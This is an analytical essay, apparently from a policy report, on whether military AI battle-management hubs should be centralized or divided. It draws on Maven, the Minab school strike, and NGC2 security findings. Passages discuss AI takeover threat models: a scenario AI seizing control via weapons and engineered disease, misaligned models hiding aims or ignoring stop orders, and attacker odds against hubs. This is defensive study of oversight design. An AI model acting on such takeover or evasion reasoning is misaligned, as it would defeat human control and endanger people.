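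The scenario is a detailed guess, as its authors admit, and 2027 was their single most likely year for such AI, not their median estimate. It suggests that securing a hub against intruders would not be enough, because the people in charge might give an AI control of it. But it also suggests that the hub was not decisive. Agent-5 gains influence over officials, companies and factories as well as weapons, and the final attack uses engineered diseases, with drones hunting down the survivors. Dividing the military's battle management among several systems would have slowed one part of this plan but might not have stopped the rest, especially if Agent-5 had supplied all of those systems.

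### "It could hack them all anyway"

Defenders of a hub have a strong reply to this. Anyone who can seize a well-guarded hub must be very good at hacking. Such a group or AI could presumably also break into many separate, less well-guarded platforms, so removing the hub would change little. Davidson and colleagues give this reply some support, since they think a group with a big enough lead in hacking could find flaws in a wide variety of military systems at once.

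The reply is right about some attackers but not others. Suppose a force has 1,000 systems with different software, a plotter needs 100 of them (10 percent), and a single alarm ruins the attempt. The chance of getting into all 100 unnoticed is the chance for one system raised to the 100th power. The table uses made-up chances for one separate system and for the hub.

| Attacker | One separate system | All 100 separate systems | One well-guarded hub |
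|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 90% | 0.003% | 10% |
| Much stronger | 99% | 37% | 50% |
| Overwhelming | 99.9% | 90% | 95% |

Separation protects a force well against the skilled attacker but hardly at all against the overwhelming one. For the attacker in the middle row, either design could be safer. If better guards cut that attacker's chance of taking the hub from 50 to 20 percent, the hub would be safer than the separate systems. This is plausible because a force can put its best defenders in one place.

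The number of break-ins an attacker needs depends on how many different systems a force uses, not on how many machines it has. One break-in may be enough to take over a hundred drones with identical software, and armed forces buy their drones in large batches.

The assumption about alarms favors separate systems. Each extra break-in gives defenders another chance to detect the attack, but somebody has to notice the signs. If a ship's radar behaves oddly on Monday and a drone unit loses its link on Tuesday, two technicians may each restart a computer and never compare notes.

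The time needed to compromise each system separately is a weaker barrier against an AI that can run many copies of itself. At two days per system, one team would need 200 days for all 100, and routine updates might close the first openings before the team finished the last. An AI running 100 copies could finish in two days. Platforms that keep radio silence would take longer to compromise, since the attacker has to wait for them to connect.

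An attacker who breaks into 100 machines one by one still has no battle manager to coordinate them. To use them together, the attacker must know where everything is, have working links to each machine and have a planner to assign targets. A capable AI could do the planning, but it would have to locate everything and set up the links while people were trying to work out what had gone wrong. An attacker who captures a hub gets all of this at once, along with the authority that makes orders look genuine.

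So the reply works best against an AI that could, as Carlsmith describes, take over very easily and by many paths. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have such an advantage if progress were very fast, but does not think this is certain, partly because slightly weaker AIs would already have been improving everyone's defenses. Against a less capable AI, the number of separate break-ins needed still matters.

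The reply also overlooks people who don't need to break in, such as a president, who has legal authority over the force. With one automated hub, a president who wants to misuse the force may need to win over only the few people who run it. With twelve separate commands, each under its own general and staff, the president has to persuade twelve generals, any of whom can warn the others.

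## The middle position: one shared picture, divided power to act

Supporters of a hub mainly want people to see the whole battle and be able to stop it, while critics mainly fear that whoever controls the hub will give all the orders. But seeing, commanding and stopping are separate powers, and a force can assign them to different people. It could show everyone the same picture, leave the authority to fire with many officers, and let someone outside their chain of command order a halt.

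*Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* (Galey, 2026), a July 2026 paper by a serving US Air Force major, makes a version of this case. Galey argues that information should reach the whole force, while subordinate commanders should decide for themselves within the limits of their superior's intent. The Mitchell Institute, the airpower think tank that published the paper, cites the Battle of Britain as one example. In 1940, Fighter Command's headquarters combined radar reports into one picture and passed it down to regional groups, whose officers decided which squadrons to send.

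The arrangement worked in a fast fight, but the German air force tested only how well it held up against bombing, not treachery. Every fighter also had a pilot who could refuse an order.

### One strike order through a divided system

In a hypothetical design that keeps the three powers separate, a strike on the missile launcher driving out of its shed would take four steps.

1. The hub labels the launcher, ranks the weapons that could reach it and sends a proposal to the officer in charge of the best-placed battery. It has no means of firing anything itself.
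2. The officer checks the proposal against a source that the hub does not control, such as the battery's own radar or a call to the drone's crew, and then signs the order with a digital key.
3. The battery's computer verifies that the signature belongs to its commander. Without a valid signature, it will not fire.
4. A halt office, which answers neither to the hub's managers nor to the battery's commander, watches the same picture and can cancel the strike until launch. It cannot order one.

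An intruder in the hub could propose a false target but would still have to fool an officer. Someone who stole that officer's key would control one battery. Someone who took over the halt office could leave the force idle but could not fire.

The design is weakest at the second step. If the officer's only view of the launcher comes from the hub, the officer will sign in good faith even when that view is false, and the hub in effect commands the battery. Dividing the power to fire therefore achieves little unless the people who hold it also have a view that doesn't come from the hub, which is awkward for a position that starts from one shared picture. The halt office is also a risk, because a plotter could use it to keep most of the force idle, and that may be all the plotter needs.

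### Two ways to divide command

In an appendix on rules for military AI, Davidson and colleagues outline two ways to keep one person from controlling too many fully autonomous weapons. One preserves the existing chain of command by giving each junior officer a small group of weapons, so a general can use a large force only by going through those officers. The other lets a large group of weapons act together but requires several people to approve the orders it receives. Larger changes in strategic objectives could need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

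A hypothetical case shows how they differ. A force has 1,000 drones, and a plotter needs 100 of them. Each officer has a 10 percent chance of joining the plot, independently of the others.

| | 50 officers with 20 drones each | 9 approvers, any 5 of whom can order all the drones |
|---|---|---|
| People the plotter needs | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that enough of them join | 57% | 0.09% |
| Drones the plotter then controls | 100 or somewhat more | 1,000 |
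| Drones left to resist | Up to 900 | None |

The 57 percent figure, which makes the small groups look far worse, overstates the plotter's chances. Finding five willing officers would usually mean approaching most of the 50, and anyone who refused could raise the alarm. Those who refused would also still have hundreds of drones to fight back with. Multiple approval makes a seizure very unlikely, but a successful one would give the plotter the whole force. A force that depends on multiple approval is also easier to paralyze, since an enemy who killed any five of the nine approvers would leave nobody able to command it.

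The assumption of independence is doubtful in both cases. Officers in a coup tend to do what they expect their colleagues to do. Nine approvers at one headquarters are also easier to gather in a room and mislead than 50 officers at scattered bases.

Either arrangement should stop an intruder who steals one approver's key, or let an intruder who steals a junior officer's key command no more than 20 drones, as long as each drone checks the signatures itself. If a central program counts the approvals instead, an intruder can take over that program without any keys. Both arrangements are weaker against a head of state who can spend years replacing officers with friends, which is a reason to let a court or legislature choose some of the approvers. Neither offers much protection against a disloyal supplier or a misaligned AI if the model that flies the drones can ignore the signatures.

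A court with a veto can block an order but cannot give one. Davidson and colleagues are much warier of training widely used AI systems to defer completely to a committee that interprets their rules, because the committee could then stage a coup itself.

Davidson and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, a hard rule against autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers would deal with an insurrection at home, so a leader planning a coup would again need their cooperation, at least while the rule held. An intruder might get around the rule by making the drones' systems register a location abroad. Davidson and colleagues also warn that the rule could have dangerous edge cases.

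### Several suppliers and simple off-switches

Dividing command among people does not help if the weapons are secretly loyal to someone else. Davidson and colleagues want militaries to buy autonomous systems from several providers, so that no single provider could enable a coup by subverting its own products. The AI models inside those systems must also come from several developers, because five contractors could all build on one developer's model, and a disloyal developer would then control the products of all five.

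Even truly separate suppliers may not provide enough protection. If five suppliers each provide a fifth of the force, one disloyal supplier has twice the 10 percent that Davidson thinks a plotter might need. Protection then depends on the other four-fifths being ready to resist, which it would not be if its weapons defaulted to inaction in a crisis.

AI systems of similar ability from different projects could also monitor each other in high-stakes settings, Davidson and colleagues note, but this would stop working if one project were far ahead. On the other hand, they acknowledge that a single national AI project might invest more in safety and guard its models better against theft. The same could be true of a single military supplier, since every extra supplier is another company for spies to break into.

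Their last proposal is an off-switch that people control remotely and that does not depend on a neural network. A model trained to obey a stop order might not obey it in a coup, especially if it was hiding its aims. A simple circuit that cuts power to the weapons would work whether or not the model obeyed. The signal might not arrive in a war, but if it did, the switch would work against both a disloyal supplier and a misaligned AI, though not against the person who controls the switch.

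| Measure | Which taker it can stop | Which taker it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups under different officers | A leader whom most officers refuse to follow; an intruder with one key | A supplier or AI that controls the model in every drone |
| Several approvals for each order | A leader acting alone; an intruder with one key | Approvers who conspire; a supplier or AI whose drones ignore the approvals |
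| Several suppliers and AI models | One disloyal supplier, or one misaligned model, if the rest of the force resists | A leader with legal authority over every system |
| Hard-coded off-switches | A disloyal supplier or misaligned AI, if the signal arrives | Whoever holds the switch |

No single measure guards against all four takers, so a force worried about all of them would have to combine several and accept the drawbacks of each.

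### Distributed control in the US Air Force

Armed forces have divided command for their own reasons. According to *Distributed Control* (Coleman, 2023), American air doctrine rested on "centralized control, decentralized execution" for more than 45 years. In 2021 the US Air Force changed this to "centralized command, distributed control and decentralized execution". In *Air Force rewrites basic doctrine, focuses on mission command, airpower evolution*, it presented the change as a response to more challenging conditions.

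The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) gives the fullest account of the new formula. Centralized command means one senior officer, the air component commander, stays responsible for all the air forces in a region. Distributed control means this commander delegates the authority to plan, prepare, execute and assess an operation to subordinate commanders, possibly down to wing level. Decentralized execution lets those who carry out a task adapt it to fit the commander's intent.

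For example, the air component commander might tell a wing to keep a stretch of sea clear of enemy ships for three days. The wing's commander would choose the aircraft, the timing and the targets. A flight leader who found the ships in a different place would change the route without asking.

The doctrine's stated purpose is to help forces survive and win. It says that relying only on regional headquarters to combine different forces "presents a vulnerability and targeting opportunity for an adversary", and it calls for units to keep fighting when they lose contact with their superiors. It does not cite the risk of those superiors misusing their control as a reason for distributing it.

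This makes the doctrine a poor guard against a coup. The air component commander decides how much authority to delegate and can presumably take it back. The doctrine generally favors keeping control at the top when communications work well, and it still describes central control through the regional air operations center as the preferred method. A coup would probably begin in peacetime, when every link would be working and control would be most centralized. The doctrine also calls for a standard suite of command systems from wing to regional level, which could leave many separate commanders with the same software flaw.

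Later documents do not appear to have changed this. The US Air Force's *Air Force doctrine realigns to create a more lethal resilient force*, which announced a wider reorganization of doctrine under General David Allvin, built on the same formula. The *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) lists a revised publication on countering weapons of mass destruction that now covers mission command (letting subordinates act on their commander's intent) and AI. Fletcher (2026) reports in *US Air Force adopts new Force Design focusing on sensors and autonomy* that in November the service published a plan for its future forces that puts more emphasis on AI, autonomy and integrated sensors.

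The existing doctrinal formula divides authority among human commanders but does not settle how much of a wing commander's authority an AI agent could exercise. According to Tucker's *Will airmen trust AI?* (2026), getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions.

### Human command with machine control

The proposal in *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) gives software a larger role. It would replace some large, expensive units with many small ones that commanders can combine in different ways. For instance, a frigate and several uncrewed vessels could replace three destroyers.

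In this scheme, the commander decides on an approach, enters the tasks into a computer and estimates the enemy's strength. The control software identifies which units are in communication and keeps their number manageable. The commander chooses which of them to make available. The software requests bids from these units, much as drones bid in a swarm auction, and each bid reflects how close, fast and well equipped the unit is. The software assembles a plan from the bids, which the commander can revise before issuing orders.

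This approach gives commanders control of whatever forces they can communicate with. A junior officer who has lost contact with headquarters still has software to do the work of a planning staff. As in the Air Force's doctrine, the aim is to survive and to decide faster than the enemy. Clark and colleagues also want to leave the enemy unsure what American forces are doing, and they expect Chinese and Russian jamming to make centralized decisions impractical.

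Mosaic warfare could limit some kinds of misuse but make others easier. An intruder who took over one commander's software would reach only the units in contact with that commander. But if every commander used the same software, one flaw or hidden loyalty could affect all their plans. Replacing three destroyers with a frigate and some uncrewed vessels also removes many of the sailors who could refuse an illegal order.

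It is also unclear how much commanding the humans would do. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, the think tank that published the study, ran three wargames comparing mosaic forces with traditional ones. The players tended to accept the software's plans "without significant question or analysis". Clark and colleagues attribute this partly to the game, which used highly simplified units and software that could not simulate the plans it proposed. Real officers with more to examine might question the plans more, but Clark and colleagues expect commanders to become more willing to accept the software's recommendations if it performs well.

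The study found evidence for many of the benefits it looked for, but DARPA paid for it, and DARPA's *Mosaic Warfare* notes that Patt had helped coin the term. The finding about uncritical players deserves more weight because it counts against an idea the study supports.

### Time and emergencies

Approvals take time, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. Suppose each approver answers within a minute 80 percent of the time. An order that needs two named people would get through in time only 64 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if any two of five people could approve it. But the larger group also gives a thief more keys to target. If each person's key has a 10 percent chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets enough keys is 1 percent with two named people and about 8 percent with any two of five.

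Armed forces will also be tempted to cut the number of people who can approve actions. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* argues that headquarters have grown so large that coordinating them slows decisions, and that AI agents could shrink them. It may well be right about speed, but replacing officers with agents also removes people who might have said no.

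A sensible compromise is to make the number of approvals depend on the kind of order. One officer could approve shooting at an incoming missile, while sending drones over the capital would need many signatures. Few legitimate orders of the second kind are too urgent to wait for a few phone calls. A patient plotter could still try to split a large order into many small, routine-looking ones, so somebody would have to track what they add up to.

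Power is harder to divide in an emergency. If an attack kills the people who must approve an action, the force cannot act, so its designers will want to let someone act alone. Whoever can declare the emergency then holds all the powers that the design had separated. A coup plotter would have reason to declare one, as President Yoon did in South Korea.

Designers could at least make the override narrow. It might allow a battery to defend itself but not to attack, expire after an hour, and alert every other command when anyone used it. The Air Force already uses "conditions-based authorities", which often last for a limited time, though it designed them for communications failures rather than a loss of trust. A narrow override would fail in some real emergencies, and a country has to weigh that risk against the danger of the override itself.

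### Perrow's dilemma and the aircraft carriers

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general reason to doubt that a force can combine central and local control. In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, he sorts systems by two properties. A system is complex if its parts can interact in ways nobody expected, as in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another. It is tightly coupled if trouble spreads quickly and leaves little room for delay or substitution. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants and weapon systems are both complex and tightly coupled.

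Tightly coupled systems need central decisions, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. If the system is also complex, it needs local decisions too, because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of several small failures at once. Perrow thought it "difficult, and perhaps impossible" for one system to provide both, and found that designers and managers usually erred toward centralization. The Tornado's crew died in such a situation, when several modest faults combined and the people on the spot had little time to understand them.

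Galey's distinction partly resolves Perrow's dilemma. The dilemma is about who decides, so a force might centralize information while leaving decisions local. But when two batteries have seconds to settle which of them fires at which launcher, some person or rule has to choose for both.

Information also has to reach the right people. Perrow's entry describes Scott Snook's study of a 1990s accident in which two American fighters shot down two helicopters carrying UN peacekeeping officials. The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and the fighters had flown past to look at them before firing.

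Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini answered Perrow in 1991 with the example of aircraft carriers, which seemed to combine both kinds of control. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but when the pace on the flight deck rises, the people with the relevant skill and the clearest view make decisions regardless of rank. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, and anyone who notices a problem is responsible for it until someone solves it or takes it over.

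Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that carriers are not a real counterexample. The carrier studies took place in peacetime, when a captain could delay or divert aircraft and safety had few competing goals. That slack makes a carrier loosely coupled, but much of it disappears in wartime. When parts of a system depend closely on each other, sensible local decisions can combine to cause a disaster, as the choices of harbor managers, ship designers and crews did in the Zeebrugge ferry accident.

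But Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because designers can often make a system simpler and looser. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits the handoffs between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. A battle manager could similarly give each command its own area and weapons. This would sacrifice some of the efficiency that justified pooling. A launcher that crossed a boundary might escape while two commands worked out which was responsible for it.

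Dulac and colleagues also observe that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing but cannot order one. A divided battle manager could copy this by letting many people stop the weapons nearest to them, while requiring several people to agree before anyone halts the whole force. A plotter who wanted most of the force idle would then have to win over many people instead of one office. The comparison is imperfect, because an aircraft that aborts a landing can usually try again, while a battery that holds its fire against a real missile may not get another chance.

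## Can people at a hub supervise and audit it?

Supporters of a hub assume that people who can see everything in one place will catch its mistakes. The 2026 war with Iran was the first large test of that assumption, because American forces ran much of their targeting through Maven. The public evidence is patchy, but it shows how fast the strikes came and includes some detail about one terrible mistake.

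### Strikes per day and minutes per strike

After the 1,000 targets of the first 24 hours, the total passed 13,000 by April 6, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) gives the campaign's length as 38 days, so the average was about 340 targets a day. An earlier CENTCOM sheet counts about 6,000 targets in the first 13 days, so the average fell from about 460 a day in that period to about 280 a day afterward.

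A simple sum shows how much reviewing this would take.

reviewer hours per day = targets per day × minutes per review / 60

Reviewing 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each would take 500 working hours. Covering those hours would take 42 people, each working one 12-hour shift. The table gives the number of people needed under other assumptions, with one reviewer per target.

| Period | Targets per day | 5-minute review | 30-minute review | 2-hour review |
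|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 7 | 42 | 167 |
| First 13 days | 460 | 3 | 19 | 77 |
| All 38 days | 340 | 2 | 14 | 57 |

The number of reviewers and the time they spent on each target are not public. Like the fan-out formula for drones, the calculation leaves out waiting and rest. It also leaves out the targets that reviewers rejected, so it gives a minimum staff size. If an analyst, a lawyer and a weapons specialist each need half an hour per target, the staff has to be three times as large.

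Even so, 126 people is not many for a military whose best targeting cell in 2003 had more than 2,000, so the strike rate alone doesn't prove that careful review was impossible. The military could have staffed it if commanders had wanted it.

Much of the reviewing also happens before a war starts. American staff keep lists of fixed targets, such as bases and headquarters, compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinize these lists, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to the former officials who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Many of the first day's targets had presumably been on such a list for years.

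Moving targets can leave less time for review. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets emerged in real time, LatestLY reported. That is about 105 a day, and four or five people could give each one half an hour. But a missile launcher may drive away in ten minutes, and hiring more reviewers wouldn't give them more time to check it.

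The software can also propose targets much faster than forces can strike them. In 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that made Maven's vision models, said the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). At that rate, reviewing each decision for half an hour would take 500 people working at once, and a team of 20 would have 72 seconds per decision. An Israeli intelligence source described spending even less time, 20 seconds per target, on the output of Lavender, an AI system that listed suspected Hamas members in Gaza. The source admitted adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

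### What a cell of 20 people can check

In the exercises, about 20 people matched the cell of 2,000, but this does not necessarily mean that the Army removed 99 percent of the checking, because much of the work that the software replaced was not checking. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that before such software his colleagues spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it, CSIS reports. If that was true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Twenty people who only analyzed data would have a third as much time for judgment as that cell had.

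Cukor's percentages are a recollection about military work in general, so this is only a rough guide. It suggests that a small cell can still do much of the thinking the old one did, provided that commanders don't use the saved time to strike more targets. An unnamed official quoted by CSIS credits computer vision with making targeting ten times faster and large language models with making it another five times faster. If a cell used all of that added speed to process more targets, a reviewer who once had 50 minutes for each target would have one minute.

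The cell still had people validate the AI's labels, though it probably lost some chances for someone to disagree. Each handover between the old systems was slow and could introduce an error, but it also showed the target to a new person, who might question it. Nobody has published how often anyone did.

The published result from the exercises concerns performance against fast-moving targets. It does not include an error rate or the share of wrong labels that the 20 people caught, so it cannot show how much checking remained. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That may be true, but those figures are needed to support it.

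### Why reviewers agree with the machine

More time helps only if reviewers use it to question the software. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and check it too little. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect this bias to be worst when events move fast and a system combines several steps of analysis into a single recommendation. A battle manager combines steps in this way when it turns sensor data into a ranked list of strikes.

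*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment to a targeting decision. In two studies, more than 500 volunteers saw a rapid series of aerial pictures, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its mark, and they had to say whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, people changed their minds in well over half of the cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected by chance.

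The size of this effect may not carry over to a real targeting cell. The volunteers had seen each picture only briefly, so they had reason to doubt their memory, while a Maven analyst can enlarge the image or check another source. But the experiment shows why a second opinion does not always improve a decision, since the volunteers treated the robot's view as evidence without knowing whether it was based on any.

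Training may reduce the bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-trust it, and the tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. This is a concern for Maven, because many of its new users probably know a little about AI.

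Take a hypothetical case in which 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and a careful reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, leaving ten. A second reviewer who starts afresh catches eight of those and leaves two. But if the second reviewer looks at the same screen, sees that a colleague has approved each target and agrees, all ten remain. A hub therefore gains little from extra reviewers unless some of them work from other evidence.

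Maven's accuracy also matters, but the public figures are old. According to 2024 Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions such as poor weather. CSIS says performance has improved dramatically since. But higher accuracy may make reviewers less alert, because someone who has approved 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

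### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, while Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

Outdated US intelligence classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility, though it had since become a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating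 the database, and the imagery they used was seven years old.

The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in entries. Its automated replacement is years late. Newer satellite pictures showed walls and a separate entrance that had not been there before, Albergotti reports, and an internet search could have found the school.

AI's role is much less clear. Albergotti's sources, speaking in March, blamed the people who built the target lists. They thought AI was less likely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than human analysts. They also said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on a list.

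Bloomberg reported in September that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review of the strike on an Iranian school named flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing factors. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes that report, but its headline overstates the finding, since AI was only one of four factors. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). Before the findings emerged, the company's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, had speculated that the investigation would show that better technology prevents such harm, according to *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning* (Fox News).

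These accounts can all be partly true. People created the wrong record, and Maven may have displayed it as designed. Staff might still have relied too much on the software if they assumed that a target on the screen had been checked when it had not. Computer vision that compares old and new images might have caught the new walls, but Albergotti's sources say reviewers would normally request that comparison only if they had already noticed an anomaly. Referring only exceptions to people has this familiar weakness, because people may never review an error that hasn't been flagged.

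Under American targeting doctrine, staff can also skip "target vetting", a human check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would omit this check on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that it had become hard to fill the jobs.

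Outsiders still cannot check any of this against the investigation's findings, which reached Central Command in April. An official told Egypt Independent that the later delay came from the need to examine failures going back years. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon publish the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). They were still unpublished in late November (Newsweek, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

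### Whether a hub spreads a wrong record or exposes it

Minab gives some support to people who want systems to be more connected. The correct information existed, and a hub linked to the analyst's tool could have shown the 2019 note beside the target. Some targeting experts want software to check targets against public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. One hub could run that check on every target across the force.

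However, a hub can make an old record look more reliable than it is. A site last photographed seven years ago may look just like one photographed yesterday if the map marks both with red squares. Lawfare argues that bad data probably led to the school strike and that AI produces bad results "at unprecedented speed and scale".

Speed matters because forces keep striking while somebody works out what went wrong. Suppose 1 percent of the records on a target list are out of date, and it takes a week after the first bad strike to discover this. A force that strikes 50 listed targets a day will hit three or four more wrong ones in that week. If a hub lets the force strike 500 a day, it will hit 35, even though the records are no worse.

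A week is the relevant period because, according to Egypt Independent, evidence was emerging about a week after the strike that American forces had hit the school, at least partly because of outdated intelligence. At the average rate of the first 13 days, American forces would have struck about 3,200 targets in that week. It is not publicly known whether anyone paused to check the age of the other records.

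No rule required a pause. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, calls for a rule that would trigger a halt, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. Any commander would find a general halt hard to accept in the middle of a war. A hub could make a narrower halt practical by suspending only the targets whose latest image was older than a set date, and that may be the best argument for having a hub. But the hub would need to store the date and source of each record, and someone would have to decide to use them.

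Record-keeping has been poor in at least one earlier case. In February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer said at the time that machine learning had helped to find targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing near a parked car, and the military later accepted that it had killed a civilian.

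When Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed, a military spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that it had. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology chief had described. If the second answer is true, the first is little evidence that AI was not involved. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose the target.

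Practice may have improved since then. Whitworth said in 2025 that the agency had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. An investigator could learn from the label how an image got its caption, but not what an officer saw or how long the officer looked at it before approving a strike.

Suppliers may not know how their models were used either. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which supplied Maven's language model, could not say in June what role, if any, the model had in the Minab strike. Suppliers have good reasons not to see classified targeting data, so the armed forces have to keep the records themselves.

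### An Army system without a log

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2), an American hub in development, began without such records. It connects the Army's soldiers, vehicles, sensors and commanders, and is separate from Maven, which serves every military branch. In 2025 the Army gave Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Anduril said it had a prototype working in a field test eight weeks later.

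On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorizing the prototype, signed a memo describing three basic failures in the prototype's security. Reuters obtained the memo, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* has the fullest account of it.

- The Army could not control who saw what. Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever that person's clearance or job.
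- It could not see what users were doing, because the system kept no log of their actions.
- It could not verify that the software was secure. The platform hosted applications from other companies that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that needed examination.

These weaknesses are worse together than any one is alone. Without access limits, a clerk who orders fuel could copy the names of local informants, and without a log, nobody could find out afterward who did it. An intruder who stole the clerk's password could do the same. Chiulli thought an enemy might gain "persistent undetectable access" and told the Army to treat the system as very high risk.

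Pomerleau reported in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the memo also blamed a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said the company had dealt with the problems during normal development. A Palantir spokesperson said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. That may well be correct, but the memo's complaints about access and logging concerned the whole system, not only Palantir's platform.

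Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process for finding and fixing such problems. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’* reports that most fixes took days or weeks and that one application still needed work. The Army held an exercise on September 15 without delay, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*.

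The episode partly supports advocates of a hub, because one official could examine the whole platform and demand changes, as they promise. But auditing has to be built in, and Anduril's team had a hub working in the field before anyone could see what its users did. Access limits and logs slow a project down and don't impress visitors at a demonstration, so a hurried team will be tempted to put them off. Oversight tools also need protection, because an intruder can break in through them.

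NGC2 is now much larger. By August 2026 it combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. In June the Army chose Anduril to lead NGC2's common data layer, the software through which all the applications share information, under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion (DefenseScoop, 2026). Army officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans and a risk assessment before joining the system, and that scanning continues afterward. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while people investigated. Army Cyber Command has also tested the system's defenses over the past year.

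These changes improve on the third failure in the memo. Scans and quarantines are less useful against the other two because they target bad software, and a user with a valid password can read the wrong files without running any. For those two failures, the public evidence of a fix is still the Army's general assurance that it fixed the problems in 2025.

The Army calls the system ready to scale and tentatively aims to field it across 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, MeriTalk reports. In August, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the Army had no detailed schedule or cost information for doing so, which is a problem of money and management rather than security.

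The Pentagon's operational test office, which independently checks whether new weapons work before troops receive them, has also lost staff. The defense secretary ordered it to cut its workforce in May 2025. The drive to field weapons faster risks outpacing the office, according to a GAO report covered in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Having one large system to inspect is less of an advantage if fewer people are available to inspect it.

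### A rule for weapons but not for advice

The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that only advises. Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider this a serious gap.

The January 2023 version of the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although it may find, track and prioritize possible targets.

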